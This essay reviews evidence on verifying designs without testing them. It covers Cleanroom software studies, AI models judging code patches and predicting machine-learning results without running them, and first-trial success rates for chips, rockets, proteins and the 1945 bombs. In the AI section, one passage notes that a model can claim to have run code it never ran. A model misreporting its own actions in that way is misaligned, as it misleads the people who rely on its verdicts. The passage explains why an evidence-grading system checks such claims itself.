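Selby, Basili and Baker (1986), in *Cleanroom Software Development*, compared Cleanroom with ordinary programming in a course at the University of Maryland. The student teams, nearly all of three people, had six weeks to write an electronic mail system. The finished systems ranged from about 800 to 2,300 lines. In 1982, ten teams used Cleanroom and could check their code's syntax but not run it. In 1983, five teams could run and debug their code as usual.

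Selby tested successive versions of every team's system and told each team which tests had failed. At the end, he ran 50 random user sessions on each system. The last column below gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference in Cleanroom's favor at least as large as the one observed.

| Average | Cleanroom teams | Other teams | Probability by chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Completeness of the required functions | 82.5% | 60.0% | 0.088 |
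| Successful sessions, ignoring repeated failures | 92.5% | 80.8% | 0.055 |
| Successful sessions, counting repeated failures | 78.7% | 59.2% | 0.134 |
| Versions delivered | 4.1 | 2.6 | 0.006 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. One of the five ordinary teams had only one member, and excluding that team raises the first two probabilities to 0.197 and 0.128. The groups also took the course in different years, so Selby knew which method each team had used.

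Students built a working system of over 1,000 lines without running it themselves. But the experiment does not show that they could have done without tests, because they used Selby's test results to find what to correct. As Selby and colleagues acknowledge, these early tests must have revealed most of the faults that the Cleanroom teams had overlooked. Even after that, about a fifth of the final sessions failed. Some of the benefit may also have come from the students knowing that somebody else would see every mistake, which Oruganti describes as an immediate psychological effect of the method.

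Twenty-four of the 28 Cleanroom students who answered a survey said they had missed running their programs at least somewhat. About 81% said they would use the method again, though most of them would not use it for every project.

### Error rates in industry

Linger also published results from Cleanroom projects at IBM, NASA and elsewhere, totalling more than half a million lines of code. Testers found an average of 3.3 errors per thousand lines, counting from the first time anyone ran the code. According to Linger, ordinary code has 30 to 50 errors per thousand lines when programmers begin to test it, so verification by argument seems to have removed or prevented around 90% of the usual errors.

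| Project | Thousands of lines | Errors per thousand lines |
|---|---:|---:|
| Martin Marietta documentation system | 1.8 | 0 |
| IBM helicopter flight software | 33 | 2.3 |
| IBM tool for restructuring COBOL programs | 52 (new code) | 3.4 |
| First NASA satellite control project | 40 | 4.5 |
| IBM printer application | 6.7 | 5.1 |

The remaining errors were usually simple, like those in Dijkstra's THE operating system. Testers found 63 errors in an air traffic control prototype, but only two were severe and only five required a design change. Customers using the COBOL tool found just 0.1 errors per thousand lines.

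This is much better than ordinary programming, but still far from reliably succeeding on the first trial. If errors are scattered independently at 3.3 per thousand lines, a 100-line program has a 72% chance of containing none, and a 1,000-line program has only a 4% chance. Errors tend to cluster in some projects, as the faultless Martin Marietta system suggests, though that system was also small.

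The figures come from advocates of the method. Linger worked at the IBM center that taught Cleanroom to other organizations. The figure for ordinary code does not come from comparable teams building the same systems, and some of the projects used only part of the method. The textbook page *Cleanroom experience* notes that most reports of success came from the method's developers, and that engineers in other organizations are often less skilled and less committed. It adds that there have been no recent reports of anyone using Cleanroom.

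### How well people judge their own understanding

A designer who skips a test has to rely on their own confidence. In Basili and Selby's experiment, the professionals thought they had found 75% of the faults but had found only 50%. They also preferred functional testing because they believed it was most effective, although they had found more faults by reading.

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a related problem they called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as a zipper, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. The participants then wrote detailed explanations of how some of the devices work and rated their original understanding again. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock. The ratings fell as people discovered how much they could not explain.

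The effect was much weaker for facts such as the capitals of countries, and people did not show it for procedures or the plots of films, so it was not just general overconfidence. The illusion was largest for devices with many visible parts, perhaps because people mistake seeing how something works for knowing how it works. Someone looking at the plans for a machine may make the same mistake.

Rozenblit and Keil's results suggest that writing out an explanation is a useful check on confidence, although they measured how well people thought they understood familiar devices, not whether they could tell if a new one would work. Basili and Selby's readers had to do something similar when they described what each piece of code did, and their estimates of how many faults they had found correlated closely with the true numbers (0.79). Functional testers' estimates showed no such correlation.

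### What a more capable reader could change

The people in these experiments missed so many faults largely because of limited attention and skill. Juristo and colleagues chose faults that each method could detect, and every fault was found by at least some of their students. A reader who never got tired or skipped a line could presumably have found them all. Reading can therefore find more faults than these participants did, and a stronger reasoner should do much better. It is hard to estimate how much better from differences between people, because years of experience were only weakly related to the number of faults that Basili and Selby's participants found.

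The experiments are a poor guide to faults that do not show in the code, because the researchers supplied a specification and a familiar programming language and counted only faults in the program itself. Linger's printer application, which depended on a large body of code from another supplier, is more informative. The team attributed 3.2 of the application's 5.1 errors per thousand lines to that code and to misunderstandings about the operating system and the C language. Checking its own logic more carefully would not have corrected the team's misunderstandings. A stronger reasoner might have avoided them by studying the supplier's code and manuals, if these were available and accurate.

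The programs were also limited to a few hundred lines, which is very small by modern standards. Linger argues that verification works equally well on large programs because the questions about a loop are the same however much code it contains. The industrial results give this some support, since one of IBM's Cleanroom products had 107,000 lines and 2.6 errors per thousand lines, below the average for all the projects.

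That still comes to about 278 errors. If all of them were slips, a reasoner that made a thousandth as many would have a 76% chance of producing the whole product without an error. But if 1% of the 278, or about three, came from false beliefs about other software, which even careful reading of the product's own code would not correct, that chance would fall to about 5%.

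## AI models judging code and experiments without running them

Researchers have recently given AI language models reading tasks like the ones they gave to people. In some tasks, the model makes an *execution-free judgment*, which means it reads code and judges what the code will do without running it. In others, the model reads a description of an experiment and predicts the result. The researchers then check the answers against the actual results of running the code or experiment.

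Most of the work on code uses *patches*, changes to a program meant to fix a bug or add a feature. A patch counts as correct if the program passes a particular set of tests afterwards, so the models are predicting test results. A patch can pass every test and still do something its users don't want, just as Gerhart's square of zeros would pass a test for equal sums.

### Comparing two patches

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, asked whether a model could tell if two patches would give the same test results. Their main model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, could search the project's files, read the tests and run short scripts of its own to check how Python behaves, but it could not run the project's code.

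In one version of the task, the model explained its thinking however it liked and answered yes or no. In the other, it had to fill in a template:

1. State what each patch changes and what the tests check.
2. For each test, trace what the program will do with each patch, and say whether it will pass.
3. If a test gives different results, name it and point to the code responsible.
4. Conclude whether the patches are equivalent.

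One pair of patches came from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django printed the last two digits of a year incorrectly for years before 1000, and each patch replaced the faulty code with one of these lines:

```
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
```

The first patch seems to pad the year to four digits and keep the last two, so 476 becomes "0476" and then "76". The second divides the year by 100 and keeps the remainder, which is also 76. The model concluded that the patches were equivalent when it worked without the template. When it used the template, it looked up `format` and found that this file defines its own function of that name, which expects a date instead of a number, so the first patch stops with an error.

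Readers of the ten-dollar program made the same kind of mistake with `equal`, but the Django case shows that a reader can avoid it by looking up a name instead of assuming what it means.

Ugare and Chandra used 170 pairs they had selected for difficulty. The template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, cutting the number of wrong answers from 37 to 19, but the model took almost three times as many steps. Most of the gain came from equivalent pairs, where accuracy rose from 78% to 93%. On non-equivalent pairs it rose only from 78.6% to 82.9%, so the template helped the model much less in finding differences.

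They then took 200 patches written by an AI agent (a model that can use tools and work through many steps), half of them correct, and this time let the model judging them compare each patch with a known correct solution. It was right 93% of the time with the template and 87% without it. A simple program that only measured how similar the two texts were was right 73% of the time, using the cutoff that worked best on these patches. Access to a correct solution therefore makes it possible to judge many patches without understanding code.

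In its remaining mistakes, the model sometimes assumed what a function did without following it all the way through, or guessed from function names when it could not see an outside library's code. It also noticed real differences but wrongly decided that they would not affect any test. On a separate set of questions about code, the model carefully traced five functions but still gave a confident wrong answer, because it missed later code that already dealt with the problem it had found.

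### Judging one patch by itself

*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task. The model had to decide whether a single patch would pass the tests. It could read the tests, but it had no correct solution for comparison and could not run anything. One of the paper's collections, drawn from the DeepSWE benchmark, has 200 patches for 73 programming tasks. The researchers matched each patch that passed with one that failed, written by the same AI agent for the same task, so the two look very similar. A model that accepted every patch would be right half the time.

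They tried a plain question, Ugare and Chandra's template, and a system of their own. In their system, an ordinary program stores the model's findings and refuses to accept a verdict until the model has supplied certain evidence. The best model, Opus 4.8, was right about 65.5% of the patches with the plain question, 69% with the template and 71% with the new system. The published scores also imply roughly how many patches of each kind the models judged correctly:

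| Model and method | Bad patches rejected (of 100) | Good patches accepted (of 100) | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.8, plain question | 40 | 91 | 65.5% |
| Opus 4.8, template | 43 | 95 | 69.0% |
| Opus 4.8, new system | 47 | 95 | 71.0% |
| GLM-5, plain question | 6 | 91 | 48.5% |
| GLM-5, template | 3 | 96 | 49.5% |
| GLM-5, new system | 10 | 91 | 50.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5, plain question | 1 | 94 | 47.5% |
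| MiniMax M2.5, template | 0 | 96 | 48.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5, new system | 4 | 95 | 49.3% |

The two weaker models accepted nearly everything, and even Opus 4.8 accepted more than half of the bad patches. If a team started with equal numbers of good and bad patches like these and installed every one that Opus 4.8 accepted under the new system, it would install 53 bad patches for every 95 good ones. About 36% of the installed patches would be faulty, which is too many to justify skipping tests that take a few minutes to run.

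The differences between methods are less certain than the difference between models. He and colleagues ran the plain question and the template only once each, and they do not claim that any method made a real difference for Opus 4.8. On their other collection, 128 patches from the SWE-bench-Live benchmark, Opus 4.8 scored about 70% with all three methods, while GLM-5 improved from 54.7% with the plain question to 63% with the new system.

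Accuracy of 93% in one study and about 70% in the other looks like a contradiction, but the tasks differ in several ways:

- With a correct solution to compare, a reader can concentrate on the places where the two patches differ. Without one, the fault could be anywhere, or there may be none.
- The good and bad DeepSWE patches come in closely matched pairs, whereas Ugare and Chandra picked their 200 patches at random, so some of the bad ones were probably easy to spot.
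- Half of the DeepSWE tasks have solutions of 844 lines or more.
- Ugare and Chandra's bugs come from a well-known public collection, which the model may have met in training. The DeepSWE tasks date from 2026.

Neither study varied these conditions one at a time. The missing solution is probably one of the more important conditions, because Opus 4.8 also scored about 70% on SWE-bench-Live, where the patches do not come in such closely matched pairs. The choice of model does not explain the difference, since Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.5.

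### Agents that test their own work

AI agents that repair programs usually write a patch, run some tests and revise the patch. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told agents not to run tests and did not install the software the projects needed. Claude Code fixed 63.5% of 200 bugs under this ban and 65.5% without it. OpenAI's Codex fixed 73.5% and 74%, respectively. The average gap of 1.25 percentage points is small enough to be due to chance.

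Despite the ban, Claude Code still ran about one informative test for every three bugs. With test commands blocked completely for 100 of the bugs, it fixed 63 of them, compared with 67 when it could test freely.

The agents' choice of uninformative tests explains much of this result, so it is weaker evidence for reasoning without tests than it appears. Between 81% and 100% of the patches that failed the official tests had already passed the tests the agents ran. An agent that misunderstands a bug is likely to write a patch and a test that share the misunderstanding. The official tests caught these errors partly because someone else had written those tests.

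A model may be able to get some of this independence without running anything. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes a method in which a model, without seeing the original bug report, works out what problem a patch appears to solve and then uses this reconstruction to check the patch. The method improved the agents' repairs more than ordinary self-correction with a similar amount of extra computing.

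### Four grades of evidence

A model's written reasons can sound convincing and be wrong. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, give the example of a C++ loop that examines a piece of text one character at a time. It continues as long as

```
str[i] != 0 && i < len
```

where `str[i]` is the character at position *i* and `len` is the length of the text. They asked Google's Gemini whether reading `str[i]` was safe. In several runs it answered that the condition `i < len` keeps the position inside the text. But the computer evaluates the left-hand condition first, so it reads the character before it checks the position. If the loop starts beyond the end of the text, the very first read is out of bounds. In other runs, Gemini considered the starting position and answered correctly.

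Sistla and colleagues translated a model's reasons into a formal notation and had a program check whether the conclusion followed from them. This caught six of the eight wrong verdicts the model had given on whether two programs were equivalent. However, they left checking whether the model's claims about the code were true for later work, so a valid argument based on a misreading of the code could still pass.

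He and colleagues took a different approach, which was to grade the evidence. In their system, each claim that the model has to support gets one of four grades:

- *Open*: the model has not supplied anything yet.
- *Filled*: the model has written something, but without a usable reference to the code.
- *Cited*: the model has referred to a particular line of a particular file, and that line exists.
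- *Witnessed*: the system itself has run something and recorded what happened.

For the ten-dollar program, the sentence "this fails on every list" would count as filled. It would count as cited if it also referred to the second line, where `equal` appears. For it to count as witnessed, the system would have to run the program on a list such as (3 4 5) and record the error.

The model proposes the evidence, but an ordinary program grades it. This matters most for the highest grade, because a model can write "I ran this and it crashed" whether or not it ran anything, and nothing else it writes can settle the question. For a cited claim, the system checks that the cited line exists, but not that it supports the claim. The verdicts on the DeepSWE patches rest on cited evidence at best.

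These grades are designed for showing that a fault exists, and the scale has no grade for a machine-checked proof that it does not.

To test whether the witnessed grade could be trusted, He and colleagues used Juliet, a collection of test cases that pairs faulty Java code with corrected versions. They removed the labels from 142 pairs and gave GLM-5 up to 12 attempts to find an input that would crash each program at a given place. The system confirmed a crash in all 142 faulty versions and in none of the corrected ones.

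GLM-5 submitted at least one attempt on 138 of the 142 corrected versions. Its task was to look for a crash, and trying an input is a sensible way to do that whatever result is expected, so the attempts do not show that it judged those 138 programs to be faulty. But the perfect score came from running the attempts and rejecting those that failed, so it does not show that GLM-5 could have told the two versions apart by reading. The check was also not completely secure, because two fake crash reports that the researchers wrote by hand would have passed it, although no agent produced such a report.

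The results are less clear for real Java projects than for Juliet. Two analysis tools raised 475 warnings about one type of crash in these projects, and GLM-5 found a confirmed crash for 293 of them. The other 182 remain undecided, because each could be a false warning or a real fault that GLM-5 failed to trigger.

### Predicting machine-learning experiments

Code that a person can read usually determines whether a patch passes its tests. The result of a machine-learning experiment also depends on what a model learns from a large body of data. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI models can predict such results.

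The researchers began with working solutions to eight old competition tasks, such as estimating taxi fares in New York and identifying dog breeds from photos. Three AI models proposed changes to these solutions, and then further changes to the modified solutions, for a total of 288 ideas. The researchers asked for half of the changes to improve the score and half to worsen it. Each model wrote the code for its own ideas, and the researchers ran each one once. After they excluded failed runs and unusable predictions, 269 ideas remained.

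Five models then predicted the new score from a description of the task, the existing code and its score, the idea, and the exact code changes. The main measure was *R*², the square of the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in score. It is 1 if the two follow a straight line perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

| Model | *R*² | Right direction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
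| Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

An *R*² of 0.49 is useful for choosing what to try. Under a simple statistical model, running only the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest out of many would give, on average, √0.49, or 70%, of the best idea's gain over an average one. But all five models underestimated how much the larger changes would matter.

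Some results were easy to foresee. One task was to predict which online requests for free pizza succeed, and one idea was to record whether the giver's username was known. Opus 5.5 predicted that this would improve the score by 2.96 standard deviations. The actual improvement was 2.75, presumably because a request with a known giver has already succeeded. In the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra was asked to make the score worse and proposed making the starting classifier's penalty on large parameter values ten times as strong. Opus 5.5 agreed that this would lower the score and predicted a fall of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00.

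Thinking longer helped the stronger models but made almost no difference to the two weaker ones. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, *R*² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. This is direct evidence that a reasoner can get more out of the same information by thinking longer.

It is unclear how much better predictions from reasoning alone could get, because nobody knows what a perfect predictor would score. Each experiment's result depends partly on chance, such as the order in which the program processes its data. If chance caused a fifth of the variation in the results, even a perfect predictor would score only about 0.8. Bansal and colleagues could not estimate this share because they ran each idea only once.

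### Learning from earlier runs

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the first fifth of a training run, along with its settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. They scored the predictions on a scale from 0, for repeating the last observed value, to 1, for a perfect forecast.

On smooth curves, the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.66, hardly better than the 0.62 of a curve-fitting method that had no information about the experiment itself. The gap was much wider on the noisy curves of reinforcement learning (training by reward), where the best language model scored 0.43 and the curve fitter 0.13. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail, which is often what a designer most needs to know.

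Zhao and colleagues found that showing a model the results of related runs cut its error on smooth curves by 39%, while letting it search the literature and run calculations added little. This need not conflict with Bansal and colleagues' results, which involved a higher reasoning setting rather than tools, and a different task. Someone with the complete code for a change can keep working out its consequences, but the first part of a curve may contain little more to find.

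One of Zhao and colleagues' smaller experiments is more favorable to pure reasoning. They trained a set of models with various code changes that took effect only after the part of the run shown to the predictors. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 read descriptions of the changes and correctly predicted which run would do better in all 36 pairs. Choosing whichever run was ahead in the part shown was right only 46% of the time. The pairs all came from one set of runs, so they should not count as 36 independent successes.

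Training on past results can make a small model a better predictor than a large one. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the records of almost 500,000 machine-learning programs. They then had it predict what 1,700 other programs would print, including error messages and final scores. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of the programs, compared with 41.1% for the better of two much larger models without this training.

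The new programs were for the same 17 tasks as the old ones. Copying the score of the most similar old program gave a score within 5% of the correct one 55.6% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the small trained model and 18.6% for the larger model. The small model's success therefore depended heavily on data from earlier tests. Ko and colleagues still ran a program whenever the model's prediction was uncertain or would have been a new best score.

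A model's estimates can also become less reliable when a designer uses them to search for the best design, because the search tends to favor designs that the model overrates. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good, and the model's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The highest estimate will typically be about 3.2 points too high.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained a model to propose improvements to other language models. They estimated that running every proposal in a typical training process would take 25,600 trials of about 45 GPU-hours each and cost over $16 million in total. So they rewarded the model according to another model's predictions, which were based on records of real experiments.

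When these records stayed fixed, the predictor eventually did worse than random at ranking the new proposals. To prevent this, the researchers regularly ran a small fraction of the proposals, chosen from those it rated highest, and added the results to its records. This largely preserved its accuracy, and the trained model made better proposals on average than GPT-6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures a related kind of saving. It gave models and human experts eight open-ended research problems. Each participant decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent did the programming. Opus 5.5 reached comparable results with 2.3 times less computing than the best expert on each task, though the uncertainty is large (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

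For the leading models, this factor has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Four more doublings would raise it to about 37. Experiments that took the expert 40 hours would then take about 65 minutes, but they would still be needed. The tasks give quick feedback, so the saving might be different in fields where each trial takes months.

### Calculations in theoretical physics

AI models have done far better at well-defined calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in many areas of theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem, and Opus 5.5 got 46 right. Several of GPT-6 Astra's answers seemed wrong until the experts rechecked and found mistakes in their own solutions.

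Without internet access, each model solved 46 problems. GPT-6 Astra failed on three more than before and wrongly labeled two of them unsolvable.

Bansal and colleagues also tested both models, so a difference in general ability cannot explain why the physics results are so much better. GPT-6 Astra did better than the other model at physics but worse at predicting experiments.

Part of the explanation is that a physics problem of this kind states all the equations and numbers that determine its answer. The models that predicted machine-learning results, however, had not seen most of the data, which can affect the outcome. For example, whether a stronger penalty helps to identify dog breeds depends partly on the photos. In one test, Bansal and colleagues also gave the models a description of the data and its first 20 rows, but only Opus 5.5 made better predictions.

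But an answer can be hard to reach even when the premises are fixed. Apart from some outside libraries, the models could read nearly everything that determines whether a patch passes its tests, yet Opus 4.8 was right about only 71% of the DeepSWE patches. A training run is also a program, and even a predictor who had its code, data and random numbers might find no faster way to get the result than running it.

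The physics models could also write and run programs, and some of the problems call for it. One problem concerns the size of the patterns that form when a fluid flows over a flat plate, and the expected solution is a three-dimensional simulation of the flow. The score of 49 out of 50 therefore measures reasoning combined with simulation. Bansal and colleagues' models had to predict each result without running anything.

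Chandra and colleagues also say their problems require a physicist to apply known techniques to a new case. Somebody had already decided what to calculate and made sure there was an answer. A designer has to do this first, and may choose equations that leave out something important.

The only problem that no model solved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, which reverses the usual direction. Many equations can produce the same curve, so the answer may be underdetermined. An engineer who tries to find the cause of a vibration from a recording has a similar difficulty. However, a single problem is weak evidence, and this one also depended on an unusual reading of its wording.

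A fairer comparison would give the models the same 50 problems without letting them run programs. If GPT-6 Astra still solved nearly all of them, fixed premises would be a much better explanation for its success. If its score fell sharply, its original success would be mostly due to the scripts it ran.

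## Physical designs at their first trial

Testing a program may take minutes, but building a new chip or rocket takes months or years and can cost many millions of dollars. Engineers therefore check these designs as thoroughly as they can beforehand, using calculations, simulations, tests of the parts, and sometimes formal proofs. *First-trial success* means a design works as intended the first time somebody builds or runs it, so its frequency shows how often these checks are enough.

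First-trial success rates are only indirect evidence about whether reasoning alone can verify a design. If engineers often fail at the first trial even after simulating the design and testing its parts, they would presumably do no better by reasoning alone. A much better reasoner might still succeed, because the mistakes may have been visible in the plans. A high success rate would not show that reasoning is enough, since tests of the parts may have caught mistakes that reasoning missed.

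### Chips

Chip designers simulate their designs in detail, as jacob_cannell pointed out. They also often run the chip's software on an emulator, a machine that imitates the chip, before any chip exists. If the first chips from the factory have a serious flaw, they go through a *respin*, in which the designers correct the plans and the factory makes a new version.

Siemens, which sells software for checking chip designs, regularly surveys the industry with Wilson Research Group. In its *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, 5% of respondents working on chips reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first version manufactured did not have to be revised and made again. The figure was 14.4% in 2024 and about 24% in 2022, according to Siemens' *Part 12*. From 2010 to 2020 it stayed between 30% and 33%, except for 26% in 2018, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and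 Formal Verification*.

Part of this fall may come from a change in who answered. Siemens recruited participants from industry lists until 2022, but since 2024 it has used a company that supplies qualified respondents. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* therefore advises caution in comparing figures from before and after the change. The fall from 14.4% to 5% took place under the new method, so it is harder to attribute to the change in recruitment.

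The 2026 survey had 320 participants from chip projects, so 5% is about 16 people. A random sample of this size would give that figure a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. But the sample was not random, and Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) notes particularly strong participation from projects that make processors and AI accelerators, which are among the most complicated chips.

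Errors in the chip's logic are still a major cause of respins. Respondents also reported problems with built-in software, safety, security, power and timing. Harry Foster, who leads the survey, warns that it does not establish why the success rate fell. In 2022 he found that design errors were the main cause of logic flaws. He also found that engineers often complained of changing, incorrect or incomplete specifications, and even a perfect reasoner could not verify a chip against a requirement that the customer adds later.

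Other failures come from interactions between parts. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* explains that a finished chip can fail under real operating conditions even when each block is correct, formal proofs succeed and the software starts up in an emulator. Different teams may have checked the parts separately, and perhaps nobody wrote down what one part assumed about another. A reasoner that could keep the whole design in mind might catch many of these failures. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that projects using formal verification and other advanced methods had fewer respins in 2024, though those teams may also be better in other ways.

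In 2014 and 2016, smaller chip designs were less likely to succeed at the first attempt, according to Siemens' *Conclusion* (2017). One reason may be *analog* circuits, which led to respins (revised and remanufactured chips) for nearly half of the designs with under a million gates (basic logic circuits) in the 2022 survey. Analog circuits work with continuously varying voltages instead of 0s and 1s, so small differences between the model and the real material matter more.

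The 5% figure also understates chip designers' skill. If serious flaws occur independently, a 5% success rate implies an average of three per chip, which is very few among billions of transistors. A team that made a tenth as many serious flaws would succeed 74% of the time. Some large chipmakers also plan for as many as four respins, according to an executive cited in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. They use the first chip partly as a test, so the success rate depends partly on how often companies try to do without one.

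### New rockets

Engineers can fire a rocket engine on a stand, but they cannot reproduce a whole flight on the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses commercial launches in the United States. Its *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) covers new rockets worldwide from 1980 to 2002 and separates makers that had never had a successful launch from those that had already produced a reasonably reliable rocket.

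A more recent list covers first flights from 2010 to March 2025. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* counts 18 failures in 40 flights, or 45%, although the list names only 39 rockets. It does not separate them by maker, but most are easy to sort:

| First flights of new rockets | Flights | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New makers, 1980–2002 | 11 | 8 | 27% |
| Experienced makers, 1980–2002 | 18 | 5 | 72% |
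| Private companies' first orbital rockets, 2010–2025 | 12 | 9 | 25% |
| Established makers, 2010–2025 | 19 | 3 | 84% |

The other eight rockets on Slingshot's list, mostly from government programs, do not fit clearly into either group, and six of them failed. The list leaves out the first rockets of at least three Chinese companies, and two of those rockets reached orbit. Including them would make the new companies' record 10 failures in 15.

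These samples are small, but the difference between makers is probably real. In the FAA's data, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favor of experienced makers only about 2% of the time. Foster makes a similar observation about chips in Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. He says carmakers and other newcomers lack the experience to know which unusual cases ruin a project, but he gives no separate success rate for them.

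The number of failures depends on what counts as one. The Space Review's *First flight facts* (2006) lists 14 failures among 29 first flights in almost the same period, one more than the FAA. It counts every mission that went wrong, while the FAA is concerned with danger to the public. Slingshot counts the first Ariane 6 as a failure, although it reached orbit and released several satellites before a problem prevented its last engine burn.

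Some companies also launch early to learn from the flight. The first Spectrum rocket, built by the German company Isar Aerospace, carried instruments instead of a satellite. It fell into the sea after about 30 seconds, and the company's head called the launch "a great success". The FAA notes in its draft guidance, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, that rockets developed this way generally fail more often at first than those whose makers try to correct weaknesses before launch. Such failures do not show that more analysis would have been useless, because the companies chose to do less of it.

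Later flights succeed more often, but partly because some rockets that fail never fly again. On Slingshot's list, 7 of 26 second flights failed, compared with 1 of 18 third flights. Kulu (2025) reports in *Small Launchers* that Relativity Space cancelled its Terran 1 rocket after a failed flight, and that ABL, another American company, switched to missiles after its own rocket failed.

Rocket makers often estimate reliability by combining the failure rates of the parts. Cross and Vesely report in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (2018) that early flights fail much more often than these estimates predict. An average rocket can be ten times as likely to fail on its first flight as it is once the design is mature. The estimates omit or understate design errors, poor quality control and faulty installation, so a calculation that is right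 for the rocket as drawn can be wrong for the rocket as built. Williams, Ross and Nieberding likewise found that mistakes in how people worked caused more launch failures than unreliable components did.

### Designed proteins

Protein designers can run many more trials. They order DNA for a set of designs, have cells make the proteins, and often get results within weeks. Much of the recent work is on *binders*, proteins meant to attach to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. One program generates many designs, and a second, often a version of AlphaFold, predicts which will bind. The laboratory tests only the most promising ones.

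Several groups published success rates in 2025. Martin Pacesa and colleagues tested BindCraft, a free design program, on 12 targets. The company Chai Discovery used its program Chai-2 to design antibodies, which are usually harder to design than small binders. Overath and colleagues collected results for 3,766 binders that various groups had designed.

| Designs | Targets | Share that bound | Tested per success |
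|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BindCraft | 12 | 46% on average | about 2 |
| Chai-2 antibodies | 52 | 16% | about 6 |
| Overath and colleagues' collection | 15 | 11.6% | about 9 |

BindCraft's success rate ranged from 10% to 100%, depending on the target. A method for designing antibodies that Nathaniel Bennett and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025 was much less reliable. For some targets, they screened about 9,000 designs.

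Chai Discovery tested up to 20 antibodies against each target, and for half of the targets at least one worked. If each design had an independent 16% chance of working, all 20 would fail for only about 3% of targets. Failures therefore tend to fall on the same targets, probably because the program's errors about a target affect all its designs for it. Trying more designs from the same program may not help much with those targets.

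These rates are high enough to make a small set of tests worthwhile, but too low for designers to skip testing. If a nanomachine needs five new proteins, and each has BindCraft's average chance of binding, all five will bind at the first attempt only about 2% of the time. A protein that binds may still not do the job its designer wants.

The published rates may also be too favorable. Researchers can choose targets whose shapes are well known, and a company has more reason to publish a good result than a bad one. The rates leave out designs the software rejected. This is fair if the question is how far to trust the software's final choices, but some of the rejected designs might have worked.

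### The two bombs of 1945

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first nuclear weapons, produced two kinds of bomb. Its scientists tested the *implosion* design in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. They had never tested the *gun-type* design at full scale when the United States dropped a gun-type bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August, killing tens of thousands of people.

The gun-type bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, so that together they could sustain a rapidly growing chain reaction. The main risk was that a stray neutron would start the reaction too soon, and the reaction would blow the pieces apart before they had released much energy. How likely this was depended on how many neutrons the material gave off by itself, which physicists could measure with a small sample.

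The Manhattan Project at first planned a plutonium gun-type bomb as well as a uranium one. Early plutonium samples, made in a particle accelerator, seemed suitable. But in 1944 Emilio Segrè's group measured the first plutonium from a reactor and found a much higher rate of spontaneous fission, in which atoms split and release neutrons without any outside cause. The rate was higher because the reactor had produced more of a second form, plutonium-240. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that this might happen, but nobody knew how serious the problem was until the measurement. The project abandoned the plutonium gun that July.

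Segrè's group found that uranium gave off few enough neutrons for the gun to work. The untested bomb also relied on other measurements:

- Otto Frisch's group brought pieces of enriched uranium together under controlled conditions to find out how much would sustain a chain reaction.
- Gun specialists fired test guns using ordinary uranium, which could not explode.
- Aircrews dropped dummy bombs to check the fuses and the way the bomb fell.

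The scientists had therefore tested nearly everything except the final explosion. They also did not need the design to be efficient. Only 1% to 2% of the uranium split, yet the explosion was equivalent to about 15,000 tons of TNT.

The implosion design used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides, which nobody had done before. Before the test, some of the physicists bet on the size of the explosion, with guesses ranging from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT. The actual explosion was equivalent to about 21,000 tons.

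Two days before that test, a trial of the explosives without plutonium seemed to show that the bomb would fail. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists, reviewed the analysis and found that the instruments would have given the same readings even for a perfect implosion. His reasoning showed that the trial was not evidence of failure, but it could not show that the bomb would work.

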